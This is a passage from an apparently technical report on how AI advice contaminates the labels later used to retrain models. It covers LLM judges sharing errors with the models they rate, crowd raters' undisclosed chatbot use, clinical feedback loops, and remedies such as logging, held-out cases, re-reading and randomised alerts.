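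These similarities affect scores when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a more capable Llama model right on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%.

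Some of this agreement arises because unrelated models can choose the same wrong option when it looks plausible, as many students do. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that estimates of excess agreement depend on what researchers assume about independence and question difficulty.

An additional problem with forecasting studies is that models can have correlated errors even when their forecasts are reasonable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, because the paper calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, so two models that both reasonably forecast 50% have identical errors whatever happens.

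Consulting several copies of the same model adds little independent judgment. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, and calculated that ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using another company's model to assist raters is therefore a reasonable choice, but developers would need to test it on the trained model's errors.

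### Help that the developer doesn't know about

Raters can also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. The developer records their ratings as unaided and doesn't know which model influenced them. A rater who uses ChatGPT while working on ChatGPT's training data may get advice that misses the same errors as the model being trained.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models for their tasks. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise scientific abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that recognises machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They cautioned that the result might not apply to tasks less suited to language models.

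A follow-up the same year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated language model use at about 30% on a similar task at Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, such as by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the figure. But workers asked not to use the models wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

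*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates, published in 2025 and 2026, that range from 0% to 35% and typically come from a single study and type of task. The researchers matched 408 weekly ChatGPT users' chat histories with their records on Prolific, rather than relying on workers' own reports or on software that detects machine-written answers. Although 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions.

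These figures are compatible, since a person who used a chatbot once in hundreds of studies counts as a user but adds little to the share of submissions. Summarising is also unusually easy to delegate. The 1% may be too low, because 76.5% of the people who shared their histories also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers didn't have those records. Choosing only weekly ChatGPT users may have raised the estimate.

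If 1% of labels involved undisclosed AI help, the reward model would probably suffer little damage, since Wu had to corrupt a much larger share to damage one. But the rate could be far higher in a single project. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a project that recruited several of them would have many more assisted labels.

About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats closest to RLHF work. Prolific's detector for AI assistance checks only open-ended text. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed that workers had used ChatGPT against instructions in 60 submissions for which researchers had already made a payment decision, and the researchers had paid for all 60.

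Evidence from commercial training work is less systematic. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc* report on internal documents from Scale AI, which supplies training data. According to the documents, contractors on a project for Google submitted "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including "GPT-generated thought processes". A Scale AI spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company removed spam before data reached customers. The documents may show that contractors submitted such material, but they don't show how much of it Google used.

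Raters' undisclosed use of AI also complicates experiments on assisted rating. Jain and colleagues recruited raters on Prolific and let those without the AI helper research each sentence online. If some of them consulted a chatbot, the comparison was partly between two kinds of AI help, and the helper's measured effect would be smaller or larger depending on which gave better advice.

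## Finding and repairing contaminated records

A developer who has already stored advised labels can try to find the contaminated ones and remove or correct them. How well this works depends on what the system logged when the experts made their decisions.

### What to log

Four entries per case matter most, and all are hard or impossible to reconstruct later:

- The model's prediction. Without it, the developer can't tell which labels match the advice and might be copies of it.
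- Whether and when the expert saw the prediction. An expert who decided before it arrived, or never opened it, made an unaided decision, and the developer has no reason to discard that label.
- The model's version. An updated model may flag different patients, so the developer has to compare each label with the prediction of the version in use at the time. Hardt's method for estimating a model's influence also needs three consecutive versions.
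- Whether the expert changed their answer. A final answer that matches the prediction doesn't show whether the expert adopted it or agreed with it anyway.

In the screening example with 1,000 patients, the records contain 190 positive labels, and 90 of them are false alarms that doctors accepted. If the system logged the predictions, the developer can narrow the search to the 170 positive labels on flagged patients. But the developer can't tell the 90 wrong labels from the 80 right ones using these entries alone, because the doctor agreed with the model in both cases.

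Asking doctors afterwards won't settle whether a prediction influenced their decision, because, as Adam and colleagues note in their 2022 paper, a prediction may bias the opinion of anyone who has seen it. They suggest recording a clinician's opinion before the prediction and again immediately after it, for a random fraction of patients to limit the disruption. A developer who kept the old model can rerun it to recover missing predictions, but the results may differ from what the doctor saw if the record now includes a laboratory value that arrived after the decision.

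It can also be hard to establish who saw a prediction. *From compute to care* describes how CHARTwatch's hourly predictions reach medical ward staff. High-risk alerts go to phones that the medical teams and the charge nurse carry. The doctors' electronic sign-out tool shows each patient's risk group, and the charge nurses receive a list of all patients by email twice a day. A log of sent messages would miss a doctor who heard about an alert from a colleague. The cautious choice is to treat every label made after the first message as advised, though this discards some unaided decisions.

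In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a record of each treatment recommendation. It holds the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the resulting action, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and the patient's later outcome. They want developers to build this in before the first patient and to ask clinicians for only one or two clicks. They estimate that a clinician may handle 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so ten seconds of typing for each would take more than an hour. The record has no entry for the model's version. It also omits the clinician's opinion before the recommendation, so it can't show how often clinicians accept a treatment they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

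### A test for echoed alarms

In 2020, Adam and colleagues proposed a simple test for feedback loops. Among the cases that experts recorded as positive, the developer calculates the share that the model had also predicted to be positive. When experts start to accept false alarms, this share rises, because each accepted false alarm adds a positive label that matches a positive prediction.

In the screening example, the share is 80 out of 100 before launch and 170 out of 190 afterwards, or 80% and 89%. The test compares the difference with the random variation in the two shares:

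*t* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / (*σ* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

*s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of positive labels, and *σ* is their pooled standard deviation. *t* is about 2.2, and chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. If doctors accepted only 17% of false alarms, as the median clinician did with wrong codes in the study by Levy and colleagues, the second share would be 111 out of 131, or 85%. *t* would then be about 0.9, and the hospital would need more than four times as many patients to detect the loop.

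Adam and colleagues tried the test on shuffled intensive-care records, and it needed between 20 and 440 new cases to detect the loop. By then, the false positive rate had hardly changed for models originally trained on 1,000 cases, but for those trained on 100 it had risen from 5% to 25% in one setting and from 20% to 46% in another. It is surprising that 20 cases could be enough, because they would include only about two deaths and four false alarms. The paper doesn't report how often the test detects a loop where none exists.

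The share of recorded cases that the model flagged can also rise without contamination. If patients start to arrive at a later stage of the disease, when it is easier to detect, the model will catch more of the cases. Better decisions by doctors also raise the share. Suppose the model flags 80 of 100 ill patients, and doctors working alone find half of those it flags and half of those it misses. Before launch the hospital records 50 cases, of which the model flags 40 (80%). After launch the doctors accept every correct alarm and reject every false one, so they record all 80 ill patients the model flagged and 10 of the other 20. The share rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, as in the contaminated example, but here every label on a flagged patient is right.

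A loop can also leave the share of recorded cases that the model flagged unchanged. Suppose the model flags 80 of 100 cases. If treatment prevents 40 of the flagged cases and doctors accept 40 false alarms, the model has still flagged 80 of the 100 recorded cases. A developer who doesn't get a significant result therefore can't assume that the labels are clean, and one who does should recheck some of the flagged cases before deleting any.

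### Monitoring when doctors act on the advice

Later methods measure a model's performance while allowing for its influence. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) considers models that predict what will happen to a patient under standard care. Doctors give many high-risk patients extra treatment, which changes the outcome, so the method monitors only the other patients. It compares predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk, because most of these patients are at low risk and overall accuracy would be misleading.

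This works if, among patients with the same score, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would fall ill. It also works if the doctors know more than the model, as long as the resulting gap between the untreated patients' risk and the whole group's stays constant. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain score would fall ill under standard care, but only 24% of the untreated ones do because doctors treat the sickest. If the untreated figure later rises to 34% and the gap is still six points, the risk for the whole group has also risen by ten points, to 40%.

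The method detects such changes with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which adds up the gaps between predictions and outcomes and raises an alarm when the total exceeds what chance would normally produce. Feng and colleagues applied it to past records from the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery.

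They also tested a version retrained every ten patients, with 40% of the new cases used for retraining and 60% for monitoring, because the statistical guarantees fail when the same cases are used for both. The AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63 and the chart raised no alarm.

Monitoring became much slower in simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the change mainly affected those patients. Hardly any of them went untreated, so the method had little data on the group where the model was failing.

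In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts hospital readmission, where clinicians could respond by scheduling a follow-up visit. They compared six monitoring procedures that account for this response with a naive one that ignores it. The naive procedure was the fastest to detect a decline when the model became worse for all patients, partly because its measured precision had already dropped when the model went into use, but in other scenarios it could be among the slowest. Among the other six, the most sensitive approach was to check whether predicted risks had become too extreme for any group of patients. Randomly assigning follow-up visits helped only in some scenarios.

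Both papers concern outcomes that change because of treatment. The 2023 paper mentions a problem closer to advised labels, which it calls circular definitions. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model rated the patient high-risk. The simulations don't include this problem. For a diagnosis, the equivalent of an untreated patient is a case the expert decided without seeing the prediction, and the developer can identify such cases only from a log.

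In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between predictive models to determine whether a change in the data has made the deployed model worse. They tested the method on a large set of hospital records. It doesn't use the labels, so contaminated labels can't mislead it. But since it looks for changes in the data, it would probably miss a loop in which the patients stay the same and only the labels get worse.

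### Dropping suspect cases

In the intensive-care simulation, Adam and colleagues tested three ways of removing suspect cases before each update:

- Drop every case that the model predicted to be positive.
- Drop positive labels at random until the share of positive labels returns to its original level.
- Drop the predicted positives on which the model was least confident, on the theory that these are the most likely to be false alarms.

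Here is what the first two leave behind in the screening example, on average.

| | Records left | Wrong labels left | Ill patients left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1,000 | 90 | 100 |
| Drop 90 positive labels at random | 910 | 47 | 53 |
| Drop all 260 flagged patients | 740 | 0 | 20 |

Dropping every predicted positive gave the best results in the simulation, closest to an ideal repair that removed exactly the false labels. Random dropping was nearly as good, and dropping low-confidence cases was worse than both. The ranking was the same when the model's initial false positive rate was 5% instead of 20%.

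The advantage of the crudest rule, dropping all flagged patients, is that nobody has to identify the errors. In the simulation, only false positives changed labels, so this rule removed every wrong label. The original training data still supplied correctly labeled positive cases. The 20 ill patients who remain in the example are also valuable because the model missed them.

The low-confidence rule needs the model's scores to be reliable, and Adam and colleagues concluded that at least one of the rule's assumptions had failed. The rule's published formula may also be part of the problem. It multiplies the excess share of positive labels by the number of flagged patients, while the random rule multiplies it by the number of all patients. In the example, the excess is nine percentage points, so the low-confidence rule would drop only 24 cases, while the random rule would drop 90. The low-confidence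 rule would therefore leave at least 66 wrong labels.

Dropping all flagged cases also causes serious problems. Only 2.7% of the remaining patients in the example are ill, instead of 10%, so a model trained on recent data alone would underestimate the risk. The new data also contain almost no patients like those the model flags, so if a new treatment halved their risk, the model would never learn this.

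Some of the measured benefit may be specific to this dataset. Dropping predicted positives from these hospital records raised the AUC even without a feedback loop, so some of the gain didn't come from removing wrong labels.

The rule also stops working when experts adopt both the model's false positives and its false negatives. If doctors accept the model's output when it wrongly clears an ill patient, some unflagged patients will be mislabeled too. To remove every label the model could have influenced, a developer would have to drop every label made with its advice.

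Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule in their retraining study of CHARTwatch. They removed patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, because the alert might have prevented one, and kept alerted patients who deteriorated. They report only that this may help.

The sepsis example suggests why it could also do harm. Of the 260 flagged patients, 80 would have developed sepsis without treatment, and treatment prevented 40 of those cases. The other 180 were false alarms, so 220 patients had no recorded sepsis. Removing all 220 leaves only the 40 who developed it. The next model would have no false alarms to learn from and would learn that patients like these always develop sepsis, although their true risk without treatment is 31%. The AUC might not reveal either problem.

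### Valuing, reweighting and correcting labels

More sophisticated methods are meant to keep the good labels and limit the damage from the bad ones. In 2022 Adam and colleagues tested two methods that estimate how much each training case helps or harms the model. Leave-one-out trains the model with and without a case and compares the errors on a separate set of correctly labeled cases. Data Shapley repeats this comparison on many subsets of the training data and averages the results. As described earlier, both were poor at finding the loop's errors.

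A likely reason is that the loop's errors come in groups. If doctors accepted false alarms for 100 similar patients, deleting one of the wrong labels changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the same mistake from the other 99. Data Shapley should be less affected, since some of its subsets contain few of the 100, but its results were no better. Both methods also took so much computing time that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

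That comparison used a neural network with four hidden layers and an initial FPR of 0.2. Dropping predicted positives was again the most effective method on the intensive-care data, followed by a reweighting method called LRE. At each training step, LRE gives more weight to cases that change the model in the same direction as a set of correctly labeled cases would, and no weight to cases that change it in the opposite direction. Without a feedback loop, LRE did worse than ordinary training because it slowed learning from new data. Like the valuation methods, LRE needs labels that the model never influenced.

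Next came a correction that the economist Jerry Hausman and colleagues published in 1998 for data with known error rates, such as surveys in which some people answer dishonestly. It doesn't look for individual wrong labels. Suppose a share *α* of healthy patients receives a positive label by mistake. In a group with a true risk *p*, the share of positive labels will then be

*α* + (1 − *α*) × *p*.

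During training, the developer compares the labels with this figure instead of with *p*. If *α* is 20% and the true risk is 10%, the expected share of positive labels is 28%. A model that estimates the risk at 10% therefore fits a group with 28% positive labels, and training doesn't push its estimate up. Adam and colleagues recommend the correction because it takes little computing time and works alongside other methods, although it helped less on the income data.

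Its weakness is using the same error rate for everyone. In the screening example, 90 of the 900 healthy patients have wrong labels, so *α* is 10%. Among flagged patients, 65% of labels are positive. Solving the formula for *p* gives a risk of 62%, twice the true 31%. But all 90 errors are among the 180 healthy patients the model flagged, so their error rate is 50%. With that rate, the formula gives the correct 31%.

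A developer who logged the predictions could therefore do much better by using a separate rate for flagged patients, but would need to know how often doctors accept false alarms. Guessing 30% instead of 50% gives an estimated risk of 51%. If doctors accept every false alarm, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and no correction can recover the true risk from the labels.

### Learning from overrides

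Dropping all flagged cases also discards those in which an expert disagreed with the model. Singh and colleagues consider these overrides the most valuable data a clinical AI system produces. In published studies, clinicians override 46% to 96% of medication alerts, which researchers usually see as a failure of the alerts. Singh and colleagues propose using overrides much as RLHF uses raters' preferences, with the clinician's choice as the better answer and the model's recommendation as the worse one.

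An override shows the expert's own judgement, because nobody can copy an answer that differs from the prediction. An acceptance may be a copy.

How much we can learn about the true answer from an expert accepting or overriding a prediction depends on the expert's habits. If a model is right 80% of the time and experts accept 87.5% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones, acceptance raises the chance that a prediction is right from 80% to 87.5%, and an override raises the chance that it is wrong from 20% to 50%. The override is the stronger signal, but half of the overrides still reject a correct prediction. If an expert accepts 95% of predictions whether they are right or wrong, neither response provides any evidence about the true answer.

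In treatment decisions, doctors can modify a recommendation as well as accept or reject it. A doctor who keeps the recommended drug but halves the dose shows that the recommendation was roughly right but the dose was too high.

But clinicians also override advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Singh and colleagues distinguish five such reasons, each calling for a different response.

| Reason | Example | Response |
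|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the system doesn't | The patient reports not taking a medicine, which the chart doesn't show | Add the information to the model's inputs |
| Clinical disagreement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is too high | Correct the recommendation |
| Practical obstacle | There is no time to counsel the patient during this visit | Leave the case out of training |
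| Local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the rule to the model's inputs |
| Lack of experience | A nurse practitioner has never started patients on this drug and refers them to a specialist | Support the clinician |

Clinicians don't usually state why they overrode the AI's recommendation, so the developer has to infer the reason from the alternative they chose, their past overrides and what their colleagues did.

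When a system mistakes inexperience for disagreement, the result is what the paper calls suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override a correct recommendation because they have never used the drug. A system that counts every override equally learns to stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant field. If the 35 clinicians' decisions count 0.3 each and the other 15 count 1 each, the totals are 10.5 against the drug and 15 for it, so the system keeps recommending it.

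Singh and colleagues count a clinician as skilled when the model predicts the clinician's choices well. But the model recommends the actions it rates most highly, so it can easily predict the choices of a clinician who accepts almost every recommendation. Such a clinician could therefore receive a high weight, which would recreate the feedback loop. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes and rejecting it if the actions it prefers lead to worse results. This check takes months of follow-up and careful causal analysis, and until enough outcomes have arrived, the system can't distinguish careful acceptance from automatic acceptance.

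Overrides are also a biased sample of the model's errors. In the emissions-table experiment, people caught obvious errors far more often than subtle ones, so a model that learns from overrides would mostly learn about mistakes that people already notice. In the screening example, doctors overrode 90 false alarms and accepted all 80 correct ones. If the training data included only the overrides, all 90 flagged patients in it would be healthy, and the next model would learn to predict that such patients are never ill.

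A model can also learn to stop making a recommendation, after which it no longer receives the overrides that might correct it. Singh and colleagues describe clinicians whose organisation has trained them to refer too few patients to cardiologists. Their overrides teach the system to suggest referrals less often, and the few patients who need one deteriorate without anyone connecting this to the missing advice. The override rate falls, which looks like progress. Singh and colleagues recommend that developers track which recommendations have disappeared and sometimes show unlikely ones again. Their paper draws on work at a single company and reports no test of the method, although they say validation is under way.

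## Collecting unadvised decisions: held-out cases and judgements made first

Most of the better ways to correct contaminated records need either some labels that the model never influenced or a good estimate of how often experts accept its mistakes. A hospital that shows every prediction to every doctor has neither. To get them, it can hide the prediction in some cases, ask the doctor to decide before the prediction appears, have another expert re-read the case later, or wait for evidence such as a biopsy. These methods protect different kinds of label and burden different people.

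### Withholding the prediction from a random share of cases

The most direct method creates held-out unadvised cases:

1. When a case arrives, and before anyone sees a prediction, the software draws a random number that puts, say, one case in twenty into the held-out group.
2. The model processes every case as usual. For a held-out case, the software stores the prediction and the model's version but shows nothing.
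3. The expert decides, and the software marks the decision as unadvised.
4. The developer compares the stored predictions with these decisions, or trains the next version on them.

In effect, the hospital continues its silent trial on 5% of cases after launch. It can then run a new model on the same cases and compare it fairly with the current one, which a silent trial of the new model alone doesn't allow.

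Withholding the model's advice keeps it from influencing a patient's treatment and tests as well as the clinician's judgement. The patient's outcome is therefore the one that would have occurred without the model. The drawback is that held-out patients lose any benefit the advice would have given them.

### Why chance has to choose the cases

Most hospitals already have some decisions that doctors made without the model, because they ignored it or it was out of service. Even if the model had no influence on these decisions, they can give a misleading estimate of its accuracy when the cases are unrepresentative. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are routine and the model is right on 90% of them, while the other 200 are difficult and it is right on 40%, so its overall accuracy is 80%. If doctors skip the model on 300 routine cases and only 20 difficult ones, its accuracy on the skipped cases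 is 87%.

Data from patients who received a score but no extra treatment have a similar problem, because doctors choose whom to leave untreated, based partly on the score and partly on things that nobody records. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn that retraining on these patients is not enough, and that the hospital has to create the held-out group deliberately.

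The random draw also has to continue for as long as the model is in use, since a batch from January is weak evidence about the patients who arrive in June. Sometimes a doctor will insist on seeing the prediction for a held-out case. If the developer drops the case, the doctors are again choosing the sample, and if the developer keeps it, the prediction may have influenced the label. It would be better to log the exception and send the case to an expert who hasn't seen the prediction.

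The chance of being held out can differ between cases, but the developer has to know it. If a hospital withholds 2% of alarms and 10% of all-clears, each held-out alarm stands for 50 alarms and each held-out all-clear for 10 all-clears.

### The size and price of a test

A model's accuracy on a random sample differs from its accuracy on all cases by chance. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about

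1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

The table uses 80% accuracy. The last column assumes that advice cuts the experts' error rate from 15% to 10%, so holding out 100 cases leads to five more errors.

| Held-out cases | Margin either way | Additional expert errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 5 |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 50 |
| 4,000 | 1.2 points | 200 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases and costs four times as many errors, so precision soon becomes expensive.

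Comparing two models takes relatively few cases because both are tested on the same ones. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the new model matched 78% of unaided decisions and the incumbent matched 71%. With 400 held-out cases, the margin of error on this seven-point difference is about five points, and the new model would come out ahead in more than 99% of such samples. On the advised records at 50% adoption, the incumbent led by 9.5 points, and collecting more of those records would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

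Rare conditions require more held-out cases. If 10% of patients are ill, 1,000 cases include about 100 ill patients. If the model catches 80% of those, the estimate has a margin of error of almost eight percentage points, and narrowing it to 2.5 would take about 10,000 cases. The false positive rate is easier to measure because the same sample has 900 healthy patients. In the 1,000-patient screening example, one update raised the true rate from 20% to 28% while the records still showed 20%. A held-out sample of 1,000 would be enough to detect a change of that size.

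These margins account only for sampling error. The estimates measure how well the model matches unaided experts, who also make mistakes. In the yes-or-no example, the incumbent was 80% accurate but matched only 71% of unaided decisions, and adding more held-out cases would not remove that difference.

Whether 50 additional errors are too many depends on what the test prevents. If it stops an update that would have raised the advised experts' error rate from 10% to 10.5%, then after 10,000 cases it has prevented as many errors as it added.

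### The best size for retraining

A developer who wants to train the next model on held-out cases alone needs many more of them than a test does. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off. Let *N* be the number of people who will either be held out or receive the next model's score, and *n* the number held out. The total cost is

*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*).

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on *n* cases. The best *n* minimizes this total. Up to that point, adding one more person to the held-out group improves the model enough to lower the others' combined cost by more than it raises that person's.

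In an invented example with 100,000 people, unaided experts are wrong in 15% of cases. With advice from a model trained on *n* cases, their error rate is 0.10 + 20/*n*, so a model trained on 400 cases doesn't help and one trained on 2,000 lowers the error rate to 11%. The table counts the wrong decisions beyond the 10% that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

| Held out | More errors among held-out people | More errors among the others | Total |
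|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1,980 | 2,030 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 647 | 797 |
| 6,300 | 315 | 297 | 612 |
| 9,600 | 480 | 188 | 668 |

Holding out about 6,300 cases, or 6.3% of the population, is best. A thousand cases are plenty for testing this model but far too few for training it. The table also shows why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise developers to err on the large side. Holding out 3,300 too few cases adds 185 errors, compared with 56 for holding out 3,300 too many.

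When a model's error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, as here, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so larger systems can hold out a smaller share. With 400,000 people instead of 100,000, the best size would double to about 12,600, or 3.2% of the population.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the rule to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin can lower the risk but has a small risk of its own, so doctors give it only to the women most likely to benefit. The researchers assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year, a new version of the score every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk. One method gave a best held-out size of 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies, and another gave 13,313. The expected totals were 8,172 and 8,164 cases of pre-eclampsia, so the exact size hardly matters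 near the best value.

The paper doesn't report how many of those cases the held-out group would add, but it puts the risk without a score at 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another. A rough estimate from these figures is that holding out 10,271 women would lead to 15 to 30 additional cases over five years. The researchers lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate the model's learning, so a real hospital would need to repeat the calculation.

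They also showed that, under their assumptions, the excess cost of never updating the score, or of updating it on patients whom it has already affected, grows at least in proportion to the population size *N*. With held-out groups and suitably frequent updates, the excess cost grows only as *N* to the power of two thirds. The proof assumes that the true risks keep changing, gradually and unpredictably, and that a more accurate score leads to better care. If risks don't change, the hospital has little reason to update the score.

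The rule assumes that each model learns only from the newest held-out group. The researchers note that combining groups from several rounds could reduce the number needed.

### Recording the judgement first

An expert can also give an unaided decision and still receive the advice:

1. The software shows the case without the prediction.
2. The expert enters a decision, and the software locks it and records the time.
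3. The prediction appears.
4. The expert enters a final decision, which may be the same.

The patient receives care based on the final decision, and the developer uses the locked decision as the label. Baltay and colleagues used this sequence in their knee X-ray study.

The hospital can also use the two answers to calculate the adoption rate, which it can't do from ordinary records. In the yes-or-no example, the expert's first answer differs from the model's in about 290 of 1,000 cases. If the expert switches to the model's answer in 145 of them, the adoption rate is 50%. If biopsies or a second reader later establish the true answers in those cases, the hospital also learns how often experts adopt correct predictions and how often they adopt wrong ones. It can then calculate how much advice improves accuracy, and therefore how much accuracy would be lost by withholding it.

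The main drawback is time. If each first answer takes half a minute to enter, 1,000 cases take a little over eight hours of expert time. For this reason, Adam and colleagues proposed in 2022 to record judgements before and after the advice for only a random fraction of patients. They would use these records to measure how often clinicians and the model agree, and would leave cases with unreliable predictions out of the next update. This makes sense for their intensive-care example, where a wrong forecast can bring about the death it predicts. For a diagnosis, it would discard the most useful cases. If the doctor's first opinion contradicts the model, the developer can keep the case and use that opinion as the label.

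Experts may take less care over a first answer if they know help is coming. The software could reduce this temptation by withholding the prediction in a random half of the cases, without telling the expert in advance. Once they have given an answer, experts may also be less willing to change it when the model is right, and the advice would then help patients less.

Recording a doctor's judgement before showing the prediction doesn't stop the prediction from affecting outcomes. A doctor who records "no sepsis" and then sees an alarm will still treat the patient. If the treatment prevents sepsis, the record won't show that the patient would have developed it. The prediction can also change which tests the doctor orders, and therefore which results are recorded.

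### Re-reading cases without the prediction

Slides, scans and texts stay the same after the first decision, so another expert can judge them later. The developer draws a random sample of stored cases and removes the prediction, the first expert's decision and any notes that mention either. Experts who haven't seen the predictions then judge each case. Ideally, two experts judge it separately and a third settles any disagreement.

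No patient loses any advice, and the hospital can start years after launch, even if nobody logged who saw which advice. However, two readers who each spend five minutes per case on 400 cases need about 67 hours between them, plus time to settle disagreements.

The re-read sample has to include cases in which the model and the recorded label agree. Re-reading only the disagreements, which PathologyWatch's export module flags, saves time but makes the test worse. In the yes-or-no example at 50% adoption, the model's measured accuracy was 85.5%. Model and label were both wrong in 11.5% of cases, and only the label was wrong in another 6%. A perfect panel that re-reads only the disagreements corrects the 6% in the model's favour but never sees the 11.5%. Measured accuracy rises to 91.5%, although the model is right on only 80% of cases.

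Re-reading works less well when some of the evidence was available only in person. A second doctor can't examine the patient as they were last year, and the notes may repeat what the first doctor concluded after seeing the prediction. Even with images, a panel may be unable to decide, as with almost half of the knee X-rays in Baltay and colleagues' study.

### Outcomes that don't depend on the model or the expert

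A biopsy, an operation or a few years of follow-up can show the true answer when no reader can. These are the only checks described here that also catch mistakes experts make on their own. They work only if someone does them regardless of the prediction and the doctor's decision.

In the earlier cancer example, doctors took biopsies from the 260 patients whom the model flagged and never found the 20 cancers among the other 740. If the hospital had also offered a biopsy to a random tenth of those 740, the 74 biopsies would have found two cancers on average. Each biopsied patient represents ten, so the estimate of missed cancers would average 20, the correct number. But by chance the biopsies could easily find anywhere from none to five cancers, giving an estimate between 0 and 50. About 72 healthy people would also have had a biopsy that they didn't need.

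Following patients over time is a gentler way to collect labels, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and a registry may record it whatever the model predicted. But this may take years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Follow-up also fails when advice leads to treatment that prevents the outcome, as with sepsis.

### Testing, retraining or both

| Design | What it protects | Testing | Retraining |
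|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction withheld at random | Judgements, outcomes and the choice of cases | Yes | Yes, but often takes thousands of cases |
| Judgement recorded first | Judgements | Yes | Yes, if done routinely |
| Re-reading without the prediction | Judgements, if the evidence survives | Yes | Usually too slow for large datasets |
| Biopsy or follow-up regardless of advice | Labels, including from experts' own errors | Yes, after a delay | Where a registry collects outcomes anyway |

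A developer can't test a model on the same cases used to train it, because the model has already learned the answers. A practical approach is to test on the newest unadvised cases, then add them to the training data.

A small unadvised set is enough to guide retraining repairs such as reweighting or correcting for a known error rate, which also use the large advised archive. Adding a few unadvised labels to that archive helps less. By Taori and Hashimoto's bound, the model's bias can still grow to five times what a single round of training adds, even if one new label in five comes from a person the model hasn't influenced.

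### Randomised alerts

Some software, like the laboratory-test models in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, advises doctors to skip the test whose result would be the label. If doctors follow the advice, the remaining results are mostly those that were hard for the model to predict, so the model looks worse than it is.

The proposed remedy works as follows:

1. The model estimates the probability of an abnormal result for each test a doctor orders.
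2. If the estimate is very high or very low, for example above 90% or below 10%, an alert is due. The software withholds it with a known probability, such as 5%.
3. The developer counts each test with a withheld alert 20 times (1 divided by 0.05), because it stands for 20 similar orders.
4. Tests for which no alert was due count once.
5. The developer ignores all orders whose alerts appeared, even if the doctor ordered the test anyway.

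The last step discards real results because nobody can calculate how likely each override was. Doctors override alerts because of what they know about the patient, and some of that isn't in the record. The developer does know the probability that an alert was withheld, because the developer set it.

Suppose doctors order 10,000 tests. The model is confident about 6,000 and right on 95% of those, and it is right on 65% of the other 4,000, so its accuracy is 83%. If doctors follow every alert, only the 4,000 uncertain tests have results, and the measured accuracy is 65%. If the software withholds 5% of alerts, 300 confident cases also have results, and the model is right on 285. Counting each of them 20 times gives

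(285 × 20 + 2,600) / (300 × 20 + 4,000) = 83%.

The researchers tried this with three models that predicted blood test results from Stanford hospital records, using 10,000 orders from 2020 for each. Without weights, the estimated AUC was up to 20% below its true value, a gap they thought large enough to make a hospital abandon a successful tool. The weighted estimates matched the true value on average at every setting. They became less precise as the withheld share shrank, because at 1% a single unusual result counts 100 times. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how doctors would respond to missing alerts.

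The same weights would work for advised labels when a hospital withholds alarms and all-clears at different rates. Ensign and colleagues proposed a similar correction for predictive policing that gives less weight to crimes found where patrols go most often.

### Objections and replies

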